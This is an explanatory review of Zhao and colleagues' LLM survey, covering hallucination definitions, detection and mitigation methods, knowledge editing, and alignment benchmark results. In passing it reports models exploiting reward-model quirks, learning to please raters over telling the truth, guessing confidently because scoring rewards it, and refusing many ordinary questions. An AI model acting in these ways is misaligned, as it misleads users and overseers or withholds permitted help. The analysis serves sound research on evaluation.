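# Hallucination, evaluation and open safety problems in "A Survey of Large Language Models" by Wayne Xin Zhao and colleagues

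## What is the survey, and how is it organised?

*A Survey of Large Language Models* is a review article on the technology behind ChatGPT and similar chatbots. It covers how developers build large language models (LLMs) and adapt them to people's needs, how people use them, and how researchers test them. A team led by the computer scientist Wayne Xin Zhao, of Renmin University of China in Beijing, first posted it on the preprint server arXiv in March 2023 and has revised it many times since.

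Zhao took his doctorate at Peking University in 2014 and is now a professor at the Gaoling School of Artificial Intelligence at Renmin University of China. His earlier work was mostly on recommender systems, topic models and social media mining, which an older Renmin staff page lists as his interests. He has since turned to LLMs. According to the computer-science bibliography dblp, he is a co-author of HaluEval, a 2023 benchmark (a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule) for hallucination. He also co-authored YuLan-Mini, an open language model that Hu, Song, Chen and colleagues (2025) designed to learn efficiently from limited data.

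The November 2023 version of the survey has 22 authors. The 2026 journal version has 23, adding Yiwen Hu, the first author of the YuLan-Mini paper. Nearly all give Renmin University as their affiliation; Jian-Yun Nie is at the Université de Montréal. The survey's statements are therefore the team's, and nothing in the text shows which are Zhao's own.

Zhao, Zhou and colleagues (2023) wrote the survey to give researchers and engineers a reference on the techniques for developing and using LLMs. They thought the field needed one because few systematic reviews existed, while the average number of new arXiv papers a day with the phrase "large language model" in the title or abstract had risen from about 0.4 before the release of ChatGPT to 8.58 afterwards. Because of this aim, they mostly treat hallucination and harmful output as obstacles to building a good system, and discuss them in chapters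 on other subjects.

The survey has reached a large audience. Its companion page on the code-sharing site GitHub had 12,233 stars in October 2026, according to Ecosyste.ms, a service that tracks open-source projects. A star is only a bookmark, so the figure measures reach, not agreement. Much of the attention came early, since Star History records the page in GitHub's trending lists only between July 2023 and April 2024. Zhao's Chinese-language page at Renmin University of China still recommends the survey to students who want to join his group.

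### The versions

The dates matter because the field moved a long way between the first version and the last.

- March 2023: the team posts the first version on arXiv.
- 23 November 2023: version 13, a major update.
- 25 September 2024: version 14, the next major update.
- 13 October 2024: version 15. Its front page still carries the label "v14" and the September date, so the two are easy to confuse. Together they make up the autumn 2024 version.
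- 11 March 2025: the team makes its latest change to the GitHub page.
- 2 February 2026: Springer publishes *Large Language Models*, a 466-page book by five of the survey's authors.
- 14 February 2026: the journal *Frontiers of Computer Science* receives the rewritten survey. It accepts the article on 17 March and assigns it to the issue of December 2026.

The autumn 2024 version opens almost exactly as its predecessor does, with the same abstract, definition of an LLM and plan of ten sections. The few visible changes include a new link to a book in Chinese and a correction to the size of the smallest model in a set of experiments from 2020, from 768 million parameters to 768.

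The journal article departs much further from the earlier text. Zhao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) call it "an updated and refined version of our earlier arXiv article", which they say has since grown into a comprehensive book. They describe the new text as concise and self-contained, and say they substantially revised its content and presentation, partly to suit a journal and partly to reflect the current state of the field. This makes omissions hard to interpret. If a problem has a page in 2023 and a sentence in 2026, they may think it less pressing, or they may have had less room. The book gives them another place for the detail. The author note in Zhao, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), *Large Language Models*, presents Zhao as the survey's lead author, so the book and the survey have the same lead author.

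### What an LLM is and how developers train it

An LLM is a neural network with billions of parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine what the network computes. Developers train it on text to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word). Almost all current LLMs use the Transformer, an architecture that directly relates the elements of a sequence to one another and runs well on parallel hardware.

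In 2023 Zhao and colleagues wrote that "large language model" typically refers to models with hundreds of billions of parameters. They acknowledged in a footnote that the field had no agreed minimum and said they would mainly discuss models above 10 billion. By 2026 they had lowered the threshold to "at least several billion". They also mention Qwen2.5-1.5B, a well-optimised model with 1.5 billion parameters that is about as proficient as early LLMs. It falls below their threshold, which suggests that the threshold is a matter of convenience.

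Pre-training is the first stage. Developers gather a vast body of text, chiefly web pages, along with books, scientific papers and computer code. They remove duplicates and poor material and cut the rest into tokens. The network then reads a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and training adjusts the parameters so that the token which did come next becomes more probable. For a text with tokens x₁ to xₙ, training tries to make this quantity, the loss, as small as possible:

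L = − Σᵢ log P(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

Nobody grades the model's answers at this point. The formula rewards agreement with the training text, and it has no separate term for truth.

Size matters because the loss falls predictably as models grow. Zhao and colleagues reproduce a law that Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI fitted in 2020, under which the loss is proportional to N^(−0.076), where N is the number of parameters. A model ten times larger would have a loss about 16 per cent lower, given enough data and computing power. Under a later law from Google DeepMind, known as the Chinchilla law, the amount of data should increase in step with the size of the model. Both laws concern how well a model predicts text, not how often its statements are true.

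A model fresh from pre-training continues whatever text it receives, so it may follow a question with an answer or with more questions in the same style. Alignment tuning is further training, often with human feedback, that makes the model's behaviour fit human preferences. The main difference from pre-training is that the training signal comes from judgements about how a model ought to respond instead of from existing text. The 2023 text places alignment tuning under "adaptation", next to instruction tuning, in which developers train the model on tasks together with good answers. In the journal article, Zhao and colleagues call the whole stage "post-training", now the common name, and say it serves to draw out abilities the model already has and to bring its output into line with human expectations and values.

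Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the best-known form of alignment tuning. In the usual procedure, developers first fine-tune the model on answers that people have written. They then let it produce several answers to the same prompt and ask people which they prefer. From these comparisons a second network, the reward model, learns to give any answer a score that predicts the human preference. Finally, a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the LLM so that its answers score higher. Developers usually subtract a penalty for drifting too far from the earlier model, so that the quantity to maximise, averaged over prompts x and answers y, is

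r(x, y) − β log [π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)]

Here r is the score from the reward model, π is the model being trained, π₀ is the model before this step, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Without the penalty, the LLM can learn to exploit quirks of the reward model and produce odd text that scores well.

The reward model means that developers don't need a person to rate every answer, but it can inherit the raters' mistakes. If raters prefer confident answers they can't check, the reward model will give such answers higher scores, and the LLM will learn to sound confident. RLHF can therefore make an LLM more or less honest, depending on what the raters know and what the developers ask them to reward.

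### How the 2023 text is built

The November 2023 version has ten sections. After the introduction, Section 2 gives the background and Section 3 catalogues resources for developing LLMs. Sections 4 to 7 are the core of the survey and cover pre-training, adaptation, utilization and "capacity evaluation", its term for testing what models can do. Section 8 is a practical guide to writing prompts, Section 9 covers applications, and Section 10 combines the conclusion with directions for future work.

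This plan follows a model from raw data to use, and it scatters the material on safety. RLHF is in Section 5, hallucination and the tests of human alignment are in Section 7, and the safety problems that Zhao and colleagues consider unsolved come up again in Section 10. In the introduction, they list three gaps in the understanding of LLMs. The third is the challenge of aligning models with human values, because models are "likely to produce toxic, fictitious, or harmful contents". "Fictitious" here covers much of what the later sections call hallucination.

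Section 7 divides abilities into basic and advanced. The discussion of each of the three basic abilities ends with a part headed "major issues", on the main weaknesses that researchers have found.

| Basic ability | What the tasks involve | Major issues |
|---|---|---|
| Language generation | Predicting text, translating or summarising it, writing code | Unreliable evaluation of generated text; weak performance in specialised generation |
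| Knowledge utilization | Answering questions with or without documents, filling in missing facts | Hallucination; knowledge recency |
| Complex reasoning | Reasoning with facts, symbols and mathematics | Inconsistent reasoning; errors in numerical computation |

"A Survey of Large Language Models" (2023) defines hallucination as generated text that conflicts with the available source or cannot be verified against it. It uses the term "knowledge recency" for the trouble LLMs have with facts newer than their training data.

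The advanced abilities are human alignment, interaction with the external environment and tool manipulation. Human alignment means conforming to human values and needs. Interaction with the environment includes planning and carrying out actions in a simulated household, and tool manipulation means calling outside programs such as a search engine or a calculator. The survey treats these abilities separately because testing them requires special arrangements beyond an ordinary set of questions and answers.

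The "major issues" parts all follow much the same pattern. Zhao and colleagues name a weakness, cite studies that document it, review the remedies other researchers have tried, and close with a short verdict in a box. The boxes are the quickest guide to the team's own views, because they state in a few lines how serious a problem is and how far the remedies go. The advanced abilities, which include human alignment, have no such part, so the survey describes how researchers test alignment but gives no matching verdict on where models fail. Readers have to turn to the section on alignment tuning and to the future directions for that.

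The division also separates problems that belong together in practice. The survey treats hallucination as a fault in the use of knowledge, and honesty as a part of human alignment. If a model invents a court case and assures the user that it has checked the reference, the invented case falls under knowledge utilization and the false assurance under human alignment, although both appear in one answer. An engineer might find the separation useful, since better access to documents could fix the first fault and leave the second untouched. But the separation makes it harder to see from the survey how much of the problem comes from missing knowledge and how much from a model's tendency to make claims without grounds.

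The journal article has a simpler plan of eight sections. Zhao and colleagues kept the four-part core but did not give the resources, the prompt guide or the applications their own main sections. Remaining challenges and open issues now have a section separate from the conclusion. The abstract now lists safety as an aim of post-training and as something evaluation should measure, whereas the 2023 abstract does not contain the word.

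### Whose findings these are

A survey is a secondary study, meaning that it collects and presents other works. Hort and colleagues (2025) required this of the papers they included in their own review, *Large Language Models: A Survey of Surveys*. Most of the survey by Zhao's team fits that description, although the 2023 text also reports some tests the team ran itself. When Zhao's team states that a remedy reduces hallucination, the evidence is usually in a paper they cite, so the claim is only as reliable as that paper. Some of the cited work, including HaluEval, is the team's own.

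The team's judgement shows in what it selects, where it places a problem and what it calls open. One example is its treatment of "emergent abilities", which large models have and smaller ones lack. In 2023, Zhao and colleagues put these abilities first among the differences between LLMs and earlier models, and called it "mysterious" why they occur. In 2026, they cited other researchers' studies suggesting that the apparent jumps came largely from the choice of measurements and the limited range of model sizes, and proposed the term "representative abilities" instead. They judged this evidence strong enough to drop a term that had been one of the survey's keywords.

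## How does the survey explain hallucination and out-of-date knowledge?

In the November 2023 version, Zhao and colleagues name the two types of hallucination in their definition, calling a hallucination intrinsic if it contradicts the source and extrinsic if it cannot be verified from the source. Their two examples come from a public LLM on 19 March 2023. In the intrinsic example, the model's judgement about the relationship between Cindy and Amy contradicts what the user wrote. In the extrinsic example, the model gets the meaning of LLM right but the meaning of RLHF wrong.

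The RLHF example fits its label badly, because anyone can look up what RLHF means and see that the answer is false. The answer is unverifiable only if the prompt is the only permitted source, and the definition doesn't specify which source to check against.

Zhao and colleagues' brief explanation is that LLMs seem to use knowledge "unconsciously" and cannot accurately control their use of internal knowledge (stored in the weights) or external knowledge (supplied from outside). This fits the Cindy and Amy example, where the model failed to use the right answer in the prompt. It fits the RLHF example less well, because it does not explain why a model that lacks a fact produces a confident falsehood instead of answering that it does not know.

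### Three partial remedies

Alignment tuning, the first remedy the survey discusses, makes false answers less likely as long as the people who write or rate the training answers can recognise false ones.

Retrieval augmentation changes the prompt instead. A program turns the user's question into a search query and adds the documents it finds to the prompt, and the model answers from them. The search may miss the right document, or the document it finds may contain errors. The model may also ignore a good document, which is the same failure of control the survey diagnoses.

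Uncertainty estimation only detects hallucinations. The survey's example is SelfCheckGPT (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023), which is designed for models whose inner workings the user can't see. It puts the same question to a model many times and treats disagreement between the answers as a sign of fabrication.

Suppose a user asks for a short biography of a minor Victorian engineer, and the model writes three sentences. The program asks the model the same question five more times, with some randomness in the choice of words. It then checks each original sentence against each new answer, scoring 0 if the answer supports the sentence and 1 if it does not, and averages the scores.

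| Sentence in the first answer | What the five new answers contain | Score | In fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| He was an engineer | All five agree | 0 | True |
| He was born in Leeds | One has Leeds; the others have Hull, York, Derby and Bath | 0.8 | False |
| He designed a bridge over the Tees | All five agree | 0 | False |

The method catches the invented birthplace but misses the false sentence about the bridge. The model has learned a common mistake and repeats it every time, so that sentence gets the same score as the true one.

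Manakul and colleagues tested the method on 238 Wikipedia-style passages, mostly about people, that GPT-3 had written. Human annotators found 73 per cent of the 1,908 sentences wholly or partly false. On the paper's detection measure, which has a maximum of 100, random guessing would therefore score 73. The best version of SelfCheckGPT, with 20 new answers per passage, scored 93. A check against the real Wikipedia paragraph was better at ranking whole passages, with a correlation of 0.86 with the human scores, compared with 0.78 for SelfCheckGPT. GPT-3's own token probabilities also identified false sentences fairly well, scoring up to 88, so they carried some information about the model's uncertainty that its text did not show.

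Repeated errors are common, even in larger models. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) looked for wrong answers that kept the same meaning across all 15 samples from a model. They used trivia and science questions and nine models from the Qwen and Llama families, with between 1 and 72 billion parameters. As the models grew, errors that varied between samples became much rarer, while repeated errors stayed about as frequent or rose slightly. They also tested semantic entropy, a method closely related to SelfCheckGPT that groups sampled answers by meaning. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.82 to 0.92 on varying errors but only 0.36 to 0.54 on repeated ones. Consistency checks therefore catch a smaller share of errors as models grow.

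Using a second model partly solves this problem, and is a better check than taking more samples from the first. Tan and colleagues found that a larger Llama model made the same error on only 9.6 per cent of the questions where one Qwen model consistently repeated an error. They also detected repeated errors better when they trained a detector on the internal states of a second model as it read the first model's answer.

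The verdict Zhao and colleagues gave in 2023, that such methods can partly alleviate hallucination, has held up well for this remedy.

### Knowledge recency

Zhao and colleagues (2023) treat out-of-date knowledge as a separate issue from hallucination. Further training on new text can update a model, but fine-tuning an LLM is very expensive, and training it in stages can cause catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses old knowledge as it learns new material. Because the same parameters serve many purposes, an update that adds recent facts can damage something else.

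Retrieval avoids both problems and was already in use through a ChatGPT plug-in that fetched current documents. Yet Zhao and colleagues say the approach seems "still at a superficial level". They don't explain why, but they next discuss changing the model's stored knowledge, which suggests they mean that a retrieved document changes only the prompt, not the weights. Without the document, the model goes back to the old fact, and it may repeat the old fact even with the document.

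Whether this is a serious fault depends on what the model is used for. Someone who wants today's exchange rate needs a current document, not a model that has memorised the rate. The objection is stronger when a new fact should affect the model's reasoning on subjects where no one would think to search for it.

Knowledge editing tries to correct a stored fact directly by changing selected parameters so that the model gives a new answer to a question, ideally without disturbing unrelated answers. Citing one study, Zhao and colleagues report that several such methods helped small language models but did poorly on LLMs. They give no cause and call the problem open. Part of the difficulty is that facts depend on one another. A model edited to name a new prime minister should also change its answers about the governing party and the previous prime minister, but not its answers about other countries.

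In the closing section of an arXiv update dated 7 March 2026, Zhao and colleagues still ask for effective ways to "inject or edit specific knowledge". This is weak evidence about the state of knowledge editing in 2026, because the section also still describes GPT-4 Turbo, a 2023 model, as the most recent of its line.

### The fuller account of autumn 2024

In autumn 2024 Zhao and colleagues added a section on hallucination to a chapter of advanced topics. They now define it as content inconsistent with factual information. They mention the intrinsic and extrinsic kinds as the practice of early research, and explain that users often supply no reference document to compare an answer with. In their place they list six kinds of factual hallucination:

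- Entity error: a wrong name, date, place or object.
- Relation error: a wrong link between things, such as which of two people was born first.
- Incompleteness: a list or summary that leaves out part of what the user asked for.
- Outdatedness: a statement that used to be true.
- Overclaim: a statement that goes further than the facts allow.
- Unverifiability: a statement that no available source can confirm or refute.

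Out-of-date knowledge has thus become a kind of hallucination. The list comes from *The Dawn After the Dark* by Li, Chen and colleagues (2024). Zhao and colleagues call it "a recent study", although five of its seven authors, including Zhao, also wrote the survey. The example of an outdated answer is that Donald Trump is the president of the United States. That answer became correct again in January 2025, so whether an answer counts as outdated depends on when the question is asked.

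The new section also gives causes, which the 2023 text hardly did. A model may copy a falsehood that appears often in its training data, and it tends to do badly on facts that appear rarely or on specialised fields the data barely cover. Other causes lie in the training method. During pre-training the model always continues correct text, but in use it continues its own, so an early slip can lead to further errors. Developers also train weaker models on answers written by stronger ones, and the weaker models pick up the errors in those answers. The prompt and the method of choosing words also contribute to hallucination.

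Zhao and colleagues describe alignment tuning as both a cause of hallucination and a remedy for it. They recommend rewarding answers without hallucinations, but warn that a model trained on human preferences may learn to please people rather than tell the truth. This is an advance on 2023 because it explains why a model might state something false even when it has access to better information.

Besides the uncertainty methods, the survey describes two other ways to detect hallucination. A strong LLM can judge the text directly, or a program can break an answer into individual claims and check each with a search engine, calculator or code interpreter. To reduce hallucination, the survey also describes changes to how the model picks each word. One method, CAD, computes the word probabilities with and without the supplied document and uses the difference to adjust the influence of the model's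 prior knowledge. CAD addresses the control problem of 2023 more directly than the survey's other remedies.

Zhao and colleagues write that more varied sampling makes hallucination more likely, but Li and colleagues, whose paper the section draws on, found that the effect depends on the subject. When they switched the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2-Chat from always choosing the most likely word to a common form of random sampling, the share of answers containing a false statement rose from 69 to 80 per cent in biomedicine but fell from 72 to 61 per cent in education.

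### The team's own measurements

*The Dawn After the Dark* tested models from 2022 and 2023, so it is now mainly of historical interest, but it is the team's most direct evidence on whether the remedies work. Li and colleagues built HaluEval 2.0, a benchmark of 8,770 questions in biomedicine, finance, science, education and an open domain drawn from Wikipedia. GPT-4 split each answer into factual statements and judged them true, false or unknown. On a sample of 1,000 questions, its judgements matched those of human annotators 92 to 95 per cent of the time, depending on the domain.

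Across the full benchmark, ChatGPT made at least one false statement in 15 per cent of its biomedical answers and 47 per cent of its open-domain answers. For the small Llama 2-Chat, the figures were 59 and 81 per cent. The team then tried the remedies on the sample of 1,000 questions. The table gives the percentage of answers with at least one false statement.

| Domain | ChatGPT | ChatGPT with retrieval | Alpaca 7B | Alpaca 7B after RLHF |
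|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biomedicine | 49 | 24 | 76 | 67 |
| Finance | 47 | 39 | 73 | 70 |
| Science | 24 | 21 | 48 | 47 |
| Education | 53 | 36 | 79 | 64 |
| Open domain | 60 | 34 | 65 | 55 |

Both remedies help, but neither comes close to solving the problem. Retrieval also helped ChatGPT less than one measure suggests. In biomedicine, it halved the share of answers containing a false statement, but the average proportion of false statements within an answer fell only from 14 to 12 per cent. In finance, that proportion rose from 14 to 15 per cent. The most likely explanation is that ChatGPT made fewer statements when it had documents to work from, and so had fewer chances to be wrong. The small Llama 2-Chat improved on both measures, and its proportion of false statements in biomedicine fell from 27 to 15 per cent.

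Li and colleagues warn that none of these figures is a rate for ordinary use. They asked ChatGPT each candidate question three times and kept those on which its answers differed most. ChatGPT's rate in biomedicine is 15 per cent on the full set and 49 per cent on the smaller sample, so the result depends heavily on which questions are chosen. Choosing by disagreement also tends to leave out questions on which ChatGPT repeats the same mistake every time, which is the kind of error that SelfCheckGPT misses.

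### What counts as a hallucination

Li and colleagues list unverifiable statements as a kind of hallucination, but in their experiments they counted only statements that GPT-4 judged false. They reasonably wanted to include only confident judgements, but as a result their percentages don't measure hallucination as they or the survey define it.

An unverifiable statement can still be true. If a model gives someone's correct birthday but the only record is on paper in a parish archive, a checker using the web can't confirm it. In *Siren's Song in the AI Ocean*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) acknowledge that researchers disagree about such cases, and note that an idea for a research paper may be sensible even though no one can verify it. They still count all unverifiable content as hallucination, to keep the standard clear. This makes labelling easier, but it treats a correct guess, an original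 idea and an invented book as the same fault.

Later surveys also classify hallucinations differently. *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) separates factuality hallucinations, which conflict with the real world or have no support in it, from faithfulness hallucinations, which depart from the user's instruction, the supplied text or the model's own reasoning. One of its faithfulness examples is a model that correctly reaches 2x = 8 and then concludes that x = 3. Zhang and colleagues use three classes, for output that conflicts with the user's input, with the model's earlier output or with established facts.

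| Classification | Wrong summary of a supplied document | False answer when there is no document | Claim that no one can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey, November 2023 | Intrinsic | Extrinsic, to judge by the RLHF example | Extrinsic |
| Factuality and faithfulness | Faithfulness | Factuality (contradiction) | Factuality (fabrication) |
| Survey, autumn 2024 | Intrinsic, but outside the main discussion | Entity error, relation error and others | Unverifiability |
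| Input, context and fact | Input-conflicting | Fact-conflicting | Fact-conflicting |

The division into factuality and faithfulness is the most useful for fixing a system because it suggests the remedy. More documents may correct a factual error, but they won't help a model that already has the right document and misreports it. The survey's six kinds are finer, but nearly all concern factuality, so the 2024 list has no clear place for the Cindy and Amy example. The list also includes incompleteness, which Zhang and colleagues treat as a different problem. A model that gives eight book titles when the user wanted ten has failed at the task without necessarily saying anything false.

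### Guessing as an explanation

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation that the survey lacks. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, they argue that pre-training makes some errors unavoidable, and that later training and testing reward models for guessing. They introduce the problem with a test from May 2025, in which they asked DeepSeek-V3, a leading open model, for the birthday of one of them and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different wrong dates.

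Their argument about pre-training compares two tasks: producing valid statements and telling valid statements from invalid ones. Any language model can do the sorting task, because one can label a statement valid whenever the model gives it more than a certain probability. If the sorting goes wrong, so must some of the production. They prove that

err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V| / |E| − δ

Here err is the share of the model's output that is wrong, and err_iiv is how often the sorting fails on an even mix of valid statements and errors. V and E are the sets of valid and erroneous statements, so the ratio of their sizes is small when errors far outnumber valid statements. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration and is small if the model gives its favoured statements about as much probability as they have in the training text.

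Birthdays, for example, follow no pattern, so a model can't work out one it has never seen and has to choose among 365 possible dates. The share of facts that appear exactly once in the training data is a good estimate of how much remains unseen. If 20 per cent of birthday facts appear once, a model fresh from pre-training should get at least about 20 per cent of birthdays wrong, even when every statement in the data is true. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, which appeared in the same month as the survey's November 2023 version, gave an earlier form of the theorem. The measurements by Li and colleagues are consistent with this, as ChatGPT and Llama 2-Chat hallucinated least about the entities that Wikipedia mentions most often.

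The theorem does not make hallucination inevitable in a finished product, since a model that always answers "I don't know" makes no errors, though it is useless. Kalai and colleagues blame benchmark scoring for the failure of alignment tuning to teach models to give that answer when they should. Most benchmarks, including nine of the ten popular ones they examined, give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that is 10 per cent sure of a date therefore gains a tenth of a point on average by guessing and nothing by abstaining.

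"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes stating a confidence target t in each question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. With a target of 90 per cent, a wrong answer loses nine points, so guessing improves the expected score only if the model is more than 90 per cent sure. The paper recommends using this rule in the main benchmarks, because a separate hallucination test would have little effect alongside all the tests that reward guessing.

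The arithmetic is correct, but the claim that benchmark scoring is a main reason why hallucination persists is less certain. Kalai and colleagues support it with a review of benchmarks and did not test whether training a model under the new rule reduces hallucination. Penalties alone would also not settle how cautious a model should be. In tests by Li and colleagues, Claude 2 refused so many open-domain questions that its low hallucination rate on them meant little.

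Still, this explanation goes further than the survey's. It accounts for the confident tone, and it is consistent with the finding that GPT-3's token probabilities showed uncertainty that its sentences didn't express. It also suggests a limit to what retrieval can fix, because the scoring still favours a guess when a search finds nothing useful. And some errors are not caused by missing documents. DeepSeek-V3 repeatedly miscounted the letter D in "DEEPSEEK", while DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, spelled the word out and counted correctly.

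In the March 2026 update, Zhao and colleagues left the section on hallucination unchanged and added one on reasoning models directly after it. The new section describes a common training method that gives these models a reward of 1 for a correct solution and 0 for an incorrect one. Kalai and colleagues say this scoring rule leads models to guess, but the new section does not connect it with hallucination.

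## How does the survey test human alignment, and what do its results show?

Zhao and colleagues (2023) judge human alignment mainly by helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. Roughly, a helpful model does what the user needs, an honest one gives accurate information, and a harmless one avoids offensive or dangerous output. They suggest testing helpfulness and honesty with TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular but false answers, and harmlessness with CrowS-Pairs and WinoGender, which are used to detect social stereotypes.

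Zhao and colleagues regard human evaluation as a more direct test of alignment than automatic metrics. For example, OpenAI had experts on AI risks test how GPT-4 handled dangerous requests. After alignment tuning on data from those sessions, GPT-4 responded improperly to sensitive or forbidden prompts much less often.

### Benchmarks, human judges and model judges

Benchmark testing is almost fully automatic, and a benchmark usually has enough items to measure a skill with some precision. However, the results can change with the wording of the prompt, the number of worked examples in it, and the rule that extracts an answer from the model's text. Zhao and colleagues therefore want researchers to report these settings with every score. They also warn about data contamination, which occurs when a model's training data includes test items and inflates the score. They think it has become more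 severe as developers collect more open data.

Human judges can ask open-ended questions and assess the whole answer, which is closer to real use. On the website Chatbot Arena, for instance, users talk to two anonymous models and report which did better. But judges differ in taste and education, a reliable test needs many of them, and other researchers can't reproduce the result.

A strong LLM can replace the human judges at much lower cost, and it can give an explanation with each score. Zhao and colleagues list three biases in LLM judges, which tend to favour answers in a certain position, longer answers, and answers they generated themselves. LLMs are also poor judges of answers to problems they can't solve, such as difficult mathematics.

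### The experiment of 2023

The team then tested 15 models. Five were closed models from OpenAI and Anthropic, available only through the companies' interfaces. The other ten were open models with 6 to 13 billion parameters, because the team lacked the computing power for larger ones. All 15 are long out of date, so the results are now of historical interest. The team measured human alignment with five automatic tests and no human judges.

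The table shows seven of the 15 models. Davinci003 means text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model slightly older than ChatGPT. Zhao and colleagues treat a higher score as better on TruthfulQA, WinoGender and HaluEval, and a lower one as better on CrowS-Pairs and RealToxicityPrompts.

| Model | TruthfulQA | CrowS-Pairs | RealToxicityPrompts | WinoGender (he / she / they) | HaluEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
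| ChatGPT | 69.16 | 18.60 | 3.07 | 62.50 / 72.50 / 79.17 | 66.64 |
| Claude 2 | 71.11 | 10.67 | 3.20 | 60.00 / 60.00 / 55.83 | 50.63 |
| Davinci003 | 60.83 | 0.99 | 8.81 | 67.50 / 68.33 / 79.17 | 58.94 |
| Llama 2-Chat (7B) | 69.77 | 48.54 | 4.61 | 47.50 / 46.67 / 46.67 | 43.82 |
| Llama 2 (7B) | 50.06 | 51.39 | 6.17 | 48.83 / 48.83 / 50.83 | 42.23 |
| ChatGLM (6B) | 63.53 | 50.53 | 2.89 | 47.50 / 47.50 / 46.67 | 41.82 |
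| LLaMA (7B) | 47.86 | 67.84 | 5.94 | 54.17 / 52.50 / 51.67 | 14.18 |

Zhao and colleagues conclude that the best model varies from test to test, probably because each test covers a different aspect of alignment, and that the subject needs more experiments. This conclusion is sound but incomplete. Claude 2 leads on TruthfulQA, ChatGPT on HaluEval and the small ChatGLM on toxicity, but some of the variation comes from how the team scored the tests, and several column headings don't accurately describe what the numbers measure.

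The five tests also leave out whether a model will help someone do something dangerous, which OpenAI's experts tested in GPT-4.

### TruthfulQA

TruthfulQA has 817 questions on topics that many people hold false beliefs about. A model that has learned those beliefs from its training text will tend to repeat them. The top three scores in the table correspond to 581, 570 and 565 truthful answers, so Claude 2 and ChatGPT are 16 answers apart, a difference that random variation alone could easily produce.

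The survey used text-davinci-003 in place of human graders, following an earlier paper. The survey itself lists weaknesses of this kind of model-based evaluation. Text-davinci-003 was also one of the 15 models tested, so it graded its own answers. It finished well behind the leaders, but any bias toward its own answers could still have raised its score.

A truthfulness score is also a poor measure of helpfulness, since a model can avoid falsehoods by refusing to answer, as Claude 2 often did in the HaluEval 2.0 tests.

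The most informative comparison in this column is between Llama 2 and Llama 2-Chat, which is the same model after instruction tuning and RLHF. In this one case, tuning raised the truthfulness score from 50 to 70 and lowered the toxicity score from 6.17 to 4.61, but it barely changed results on the other three tests, which measure stereotypes and the ability to spot hallucinations.

### CrowS-Pairs, WinoGender and RealToxicityPrompts

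CrowS-Pairs consists of pairs of nearly identical sentences, one of which expresses a stereotype more strongly than the other. The tester compares their perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is according to the model. The usual score is the percentage of pairs in which the model gives the more stereotyped sentence the higher probability. The neutral score is 50, because a model with no preference would favor the more stereotyped sentence about half the time.

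On that reading, Davinci003's score of 0.99 would mean that it preferred the less stereotyped sentence in 99 pairs out of 100, which would be a very strong preference, not neutrality. The choice of scale also affects how the open models rank. Zhao and colleagues name Vicuna (13B) as the best open model on this test, with 45.95, but if 50 is the ideal, ChatGLM is better, with 50.53.

Zhao and colleagues may not have used the usual score. They describe their measure as the accuracy of recognising biased sentences, which would make a high score good, yet they mark low scores as better. They also don't explain how they obtained perplexities from closed models, whose owners often withhold the probabilities needed to compute them. All five closed models scored below 33 and all ten open models above 45. Such a clear split may mean that they measured the two groups differently, in which case the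 groups' scores aren't comparable.

WinoGender tests whether a model links a pronoun to the right person. In a sentence such as "The plumber told the customer that she had fixed the leak", "she" must be the plumber. A model that associates plumbing with men may choose the customer instead. The team reports accuracy separately for "he", "she" and "they".

With two people to choose from, a model that guesses would average 50 per cent. Nearly all the scores are multiples of 1/120, so each is probably based on about 120 sentences, and chance alone would often move it by four or five points. None of the ten open models can be confidently distinguished from one that guesses. A model that guesses would also do equally well with every pronoun, so it would appear unbiased. The gap between pronouns is a better sign of bias in a model that can do the task. ChatGPT resolved "they" correctly in 79 per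 cent of sentences and "he" in only 63 per cent, a gap that Zhao and colleagues don't discuss.

RealToxicityPrompts gives a model the beginning of a text and measures how toxic its continuation is. Zhao and colleagues drew 10,000 prompts at random and scored the results with Perspective API, an online service that estimates how likely readers are to find a comment toxic. The 7-billion-parameter version of Pythia, an open model, scored 13.02 and the 12-billion version 6.59, which the survey cites as an example of how much even closely related models can differ. The test measures offensive wording, so a model that politely gives harmful advice can do very well on it.

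### HaluEval

The fifth test is *HaluEval* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2023), and four of the five people who wrote it also co-wrote the survey. Zhao and colleagues discuss it as a test of hallucination, under knowledge utilization, but report its scores under human alignment.

HaluEval measures whether a model can recognise a hallucination in a text it is given. It does not measure how often the model hallucinates in its own answers, and a model could do well on one measure and badly on the other. The benchmark has 35,000 samples from two sources.

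ChatGPT produced 30,000 of the examples, split equally between question answering, dialogue and summarisation. For each item, Li and colleagues gave ChatGPT the correct answer and asked for a plausible false one. For example, if the right answer was U.S. Highway 60, the false one might be U.S. Highway 70. They obtained two false versions using different styles of instruction, then had ChatGPT choose the more convincing one.

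The other 5,000 samples are ordinary user requests with ChatGPT's real responses. The team chose the requests much as it later did for HaluEval 2.0, keeping those for which three sampled responses differed most. Three people labelled each response, and the majority decided the final label. They marked 977 responses, or 19.5 per cent, as containing something unverifiable, false or irrelevant. Their agreement was high, with a kappa of 0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

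Because of this selection, 19.5 per cent is not ChatGPT's normal error rate. *HalluLens* (2025), a later hallucination benchmark paper, warns that, for the same reason, HaluEval 2.0 may overstate hallucination in real use.

In the test, the model sees one answer and must decide whether it contains a hallucination. For the 30,000 generated items, the team showed either the correct or the false version at random, so guessing scores about 50 per cent. Only about a fifth of the responses to the 5,000 user requests contain a hallucination, so always answering "no" would be right 80.46 per cent of the time. In the paper's main comparison of models, the highest score on these requests was 80.42 per cent, just below that baseline. ChatGPT scored 79.44 per cent in that comparison but 86.22 per cent in another of the paper's tables.

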